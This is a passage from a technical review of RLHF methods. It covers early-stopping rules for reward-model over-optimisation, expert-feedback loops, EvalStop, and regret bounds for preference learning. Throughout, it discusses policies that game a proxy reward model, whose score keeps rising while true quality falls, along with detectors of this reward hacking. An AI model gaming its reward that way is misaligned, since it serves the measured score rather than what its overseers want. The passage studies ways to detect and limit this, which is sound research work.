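Wolf and colleagues trained for the full 6,000 steps in every round, even if the gold score had begun to fall. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested a method that stops training when quality falls and then asks an expert for more feedback. The expert is again simulated, here by a stronger Claude model that writes a critique and gives a score out of 100. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment.

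Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but took on the order of 100,000 grades. To save grades, Ye and Benton used a copy of the weaker model as the reward model. For stories, their first method works as follows:

1. The expert model turns ten graded stories into a scoring guide for the reward model. The system makes 20 such guides and keeps the three whose scores agree best with the expert's on 800 stories.
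2. The policy trains for 50 steps against the average score from the three guides.
3. The expert grades 100 new stories. If the average has fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last checkpoint, the system goes back to step 1 with fresh stories. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

This is a patience rule that triggers after one bad check. If the standard deviation refers to the uncertainty in the change between checkpoints, a policy whose quality hasn't changed will trigger the rule at 16% of checks. The rule can also miss a slow decline, because it compares each checkpoint only with the previous one.

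The second method fine-tunes the reward model on the expert's critiques and scores. It updates the reward model at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps, without checking for over-optimisation. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved.

| Task and reward model | Reduction in expert grades | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, original grading prompt | — | 8% |
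| Stories, scoring guides | 50-fold | Up to 35% |
| Stories, fine-tuned with less data | Up to 20-fold | About 80% |
| Stories, fine-tuned with more data | 3-fold | 100% |
| Plans, original grading prompt | — | 39% |
| Plans, scoring guides | 30-fold | About 35% |
| Plans, fine-tuned | 10-fold | 100% |

The stories ended about 25 points below the best achievable score with a 50-fold saving, and about 8 points below it with a 20-fold saving. For plans, the scoring guides were no better than the original prompt, which needed expert grades only to find the stopping point.

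The method that detected over-optimisation did worse than the one that followed a schedule. This result reflects the reward models more than the stopping rule. After the first update, new scoring guides hardly improved the results, so stopping at the right moment helped little. The method used most of the expert's grades to choose guides and check for over-optimisation, and only a few to write the guides.

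The written critiques were essential. A reward model trained only on the expert's scores was over-optimised within 200 steps of every update, even with as much data as the best version. One trained on critiques without scores did as well as one trained on both.

In these experiments, the fine-tuned method achieved the full improvement even though it always continued from its current policy instead of restarting. Restarting worked as well, but only with reward models from the second update onwards, which had been trained on responses from a partly trained policy. Continuing may therefore be safe as long as the policy has not over-optimised. Ye and Benton likewise found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

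A warning sign that is easier to measure would reduce the number of expert grades needed. Ye and Benton measured how well the reward model and the expert agreed about which responses to a prompt were better. This agreement fell during training, and fell faster with poor reward models. But the expert's scores sometimes fell while agreement was still positive, and measuring agreement precisely took about 1,000 grades. The results come from two tasks with only one or two runs per method, and the expert model's scores for the same story varied by four to five points.

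### Stopping after two declines

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for companies that run many training jobs on shared computers. It ends a run when the model's score on a separate evaluation has fallen at k checks in a row, then keeps the best checkpoint and frees the processors for other jobs. The rule can't use the reward model's score, because that score keeps rising during over-optimisation.

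The rule was tested in a simulator with 200 jobs, about 160 of them RLHF runs. In 60% of the RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, quality rose until the end. With k = 2, the rule caught 99.3% of the runs that over-optimised, and 98.3% of its stops were correct. It reduced the computing time spent after the peak by 22% and the average time to complete a job by 9%.

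The rule stopped 1.5% of the jobs that should have continued. Those jobs appear to include other kinds of training besides RLHF. For healthy RLHF runs alone, the rate would be a little over 2%. Stopping every RLHF run at 65% of its planned length saved more time, but 43% of those stops were mistaken.

| Declines in a row, k | Runs stopped | Computing time spent after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| No stopping rule | 0 | 34.5% |
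| 1 | 127 | 19.4% |
| 2 | 93 | 26.9% |
| 3 | 57 | 32.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 34.6% |

About 92 runs over-optimised, so with k = 1 at least 35 of the stops were mistaken. With k = 4 the rule almost never stopped a run, for the same reason that a long patience has no effect under a short iteration limit. The system checked each run after every 15% of its planned length, so a run that peaked at 60% had too few checks left for four declines. Checking every 5% raised the share of planned computing time saved from 10% to 24%, while checking every 30% saved less than 1%.

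All the training curves were artificial, and the healthy ones rose throughout, so two declines in a row were unlikely to occur by chance. If quality instead stays level over six checks and only random error moves the scores, two declines in a row will occur about half the time. Stopping on such a plateau does little harm unless quality would have risen again later. The rule also performed worse in the simulator when the scores had more error. With a standard deviation of 0.12, it caught only 70% of the over-optimised runs, and 19% of its stops were mistaken.

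EvalStop relies on a benchmark that can measure quality cheaply. Frequent checks become expensive if people have to judge every checkpoint. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter model. As judged by GPT-4, stopping this way substantially improved the results of a standard reward model and did better than adding a KL penalty.

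### What the regret bounds leave out

None of these stopping rules comes with a proof that the final policy will be good. Learning theorists have proved regret bounds for more idealised loops. In Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, each round has three steps:

1. An exploring policy writes a response chosen to be informative about the reward, and the last round's policy writes another. A judge picks the better one.
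2. The agent keeps every reward function that explains the answers so far almost as well as the best-fitting one.
3. It chooses the policy with the largest improvement over the last one under the least favourable of these rewards.

With high probability, the total regret after K rounds is at most of order κ × d × √K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features, and κ reflects how little a one-sided comparison reveals about the size of the difference in reward. If rewards can differ by up to 3, κ is about 22, and if they can differ by up to 10, it is about 22,000. When the reward is a sum over the H words or word fragments in a response, the bound grows to κ × d × H^(3/2) × √K. No method can do better than order dH√K for such summed rewards, or order d√K in the original setting.

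The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features, that the judge follows the logistic model, and that the agent can solve the third step exactly. Bringing some round's policy within ε of the best takes on the order of κ²d²/ε² comparisons, where d is the number of features. The reward model in Jia's experiments puts one trainable layer on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter model, which for LLaMA2-7B means 4,096 features. With κ = 22 and ε = 0.1, that would require about 800 billion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

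The experiments used fewer than 10,000 comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge and gradient steps instead of the exact solution. Average accuracy on five benchmarks still rose from 48.4% to about 57%, compared with 49.9% for ordinary iterated RLHF with the same number of rounds. The method seems useful, but the bound doesn't explain why so few comparisons were enough.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse a loop that is closer to restarting with all the data. In each round it refits the reward to every comparison so far and takes the exact best policy relative to a fixed base model. For N candidate reward functions and a tolerated failure probability δ, the total regret after T rounds is of order

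e^η × d × log(NT/δ)

where d measures the complexity of the candidates and η is 1/β, the inverse of the KL penalty's weight. This grows much more slowly than √T, and *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves a limit that doesn't grow with T at all, under conditions that include bounded rewards.

The factor e^η makes the bound of Wu and colleagues useful only when the penalty is strong. In their simulations η is 1, so with rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than 2.7 times as likely as under the base model, and the policy stays within one nat of that model. Wolf and colleagues used β = 0.0001, so η would be 10,000 and e^η would have more than 4,000 digits. Ye and Benton used no KL penalty when training the story writer, so the bound is infinite.

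Jia also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, as do Wu and colleagues. In practice, a reward model may be unable to represent what people want, however many comparisons it learns from. The proofs treat the judge's preferences as fixed and put no cost on a comparison. They also replace training with an exact calculation, so they have no intermediate checkpoints at which quality could peak before falling. Jia's result guarantees a good policy in at least one round but doesn't identify which round, so a developer would need further judgements to find it.
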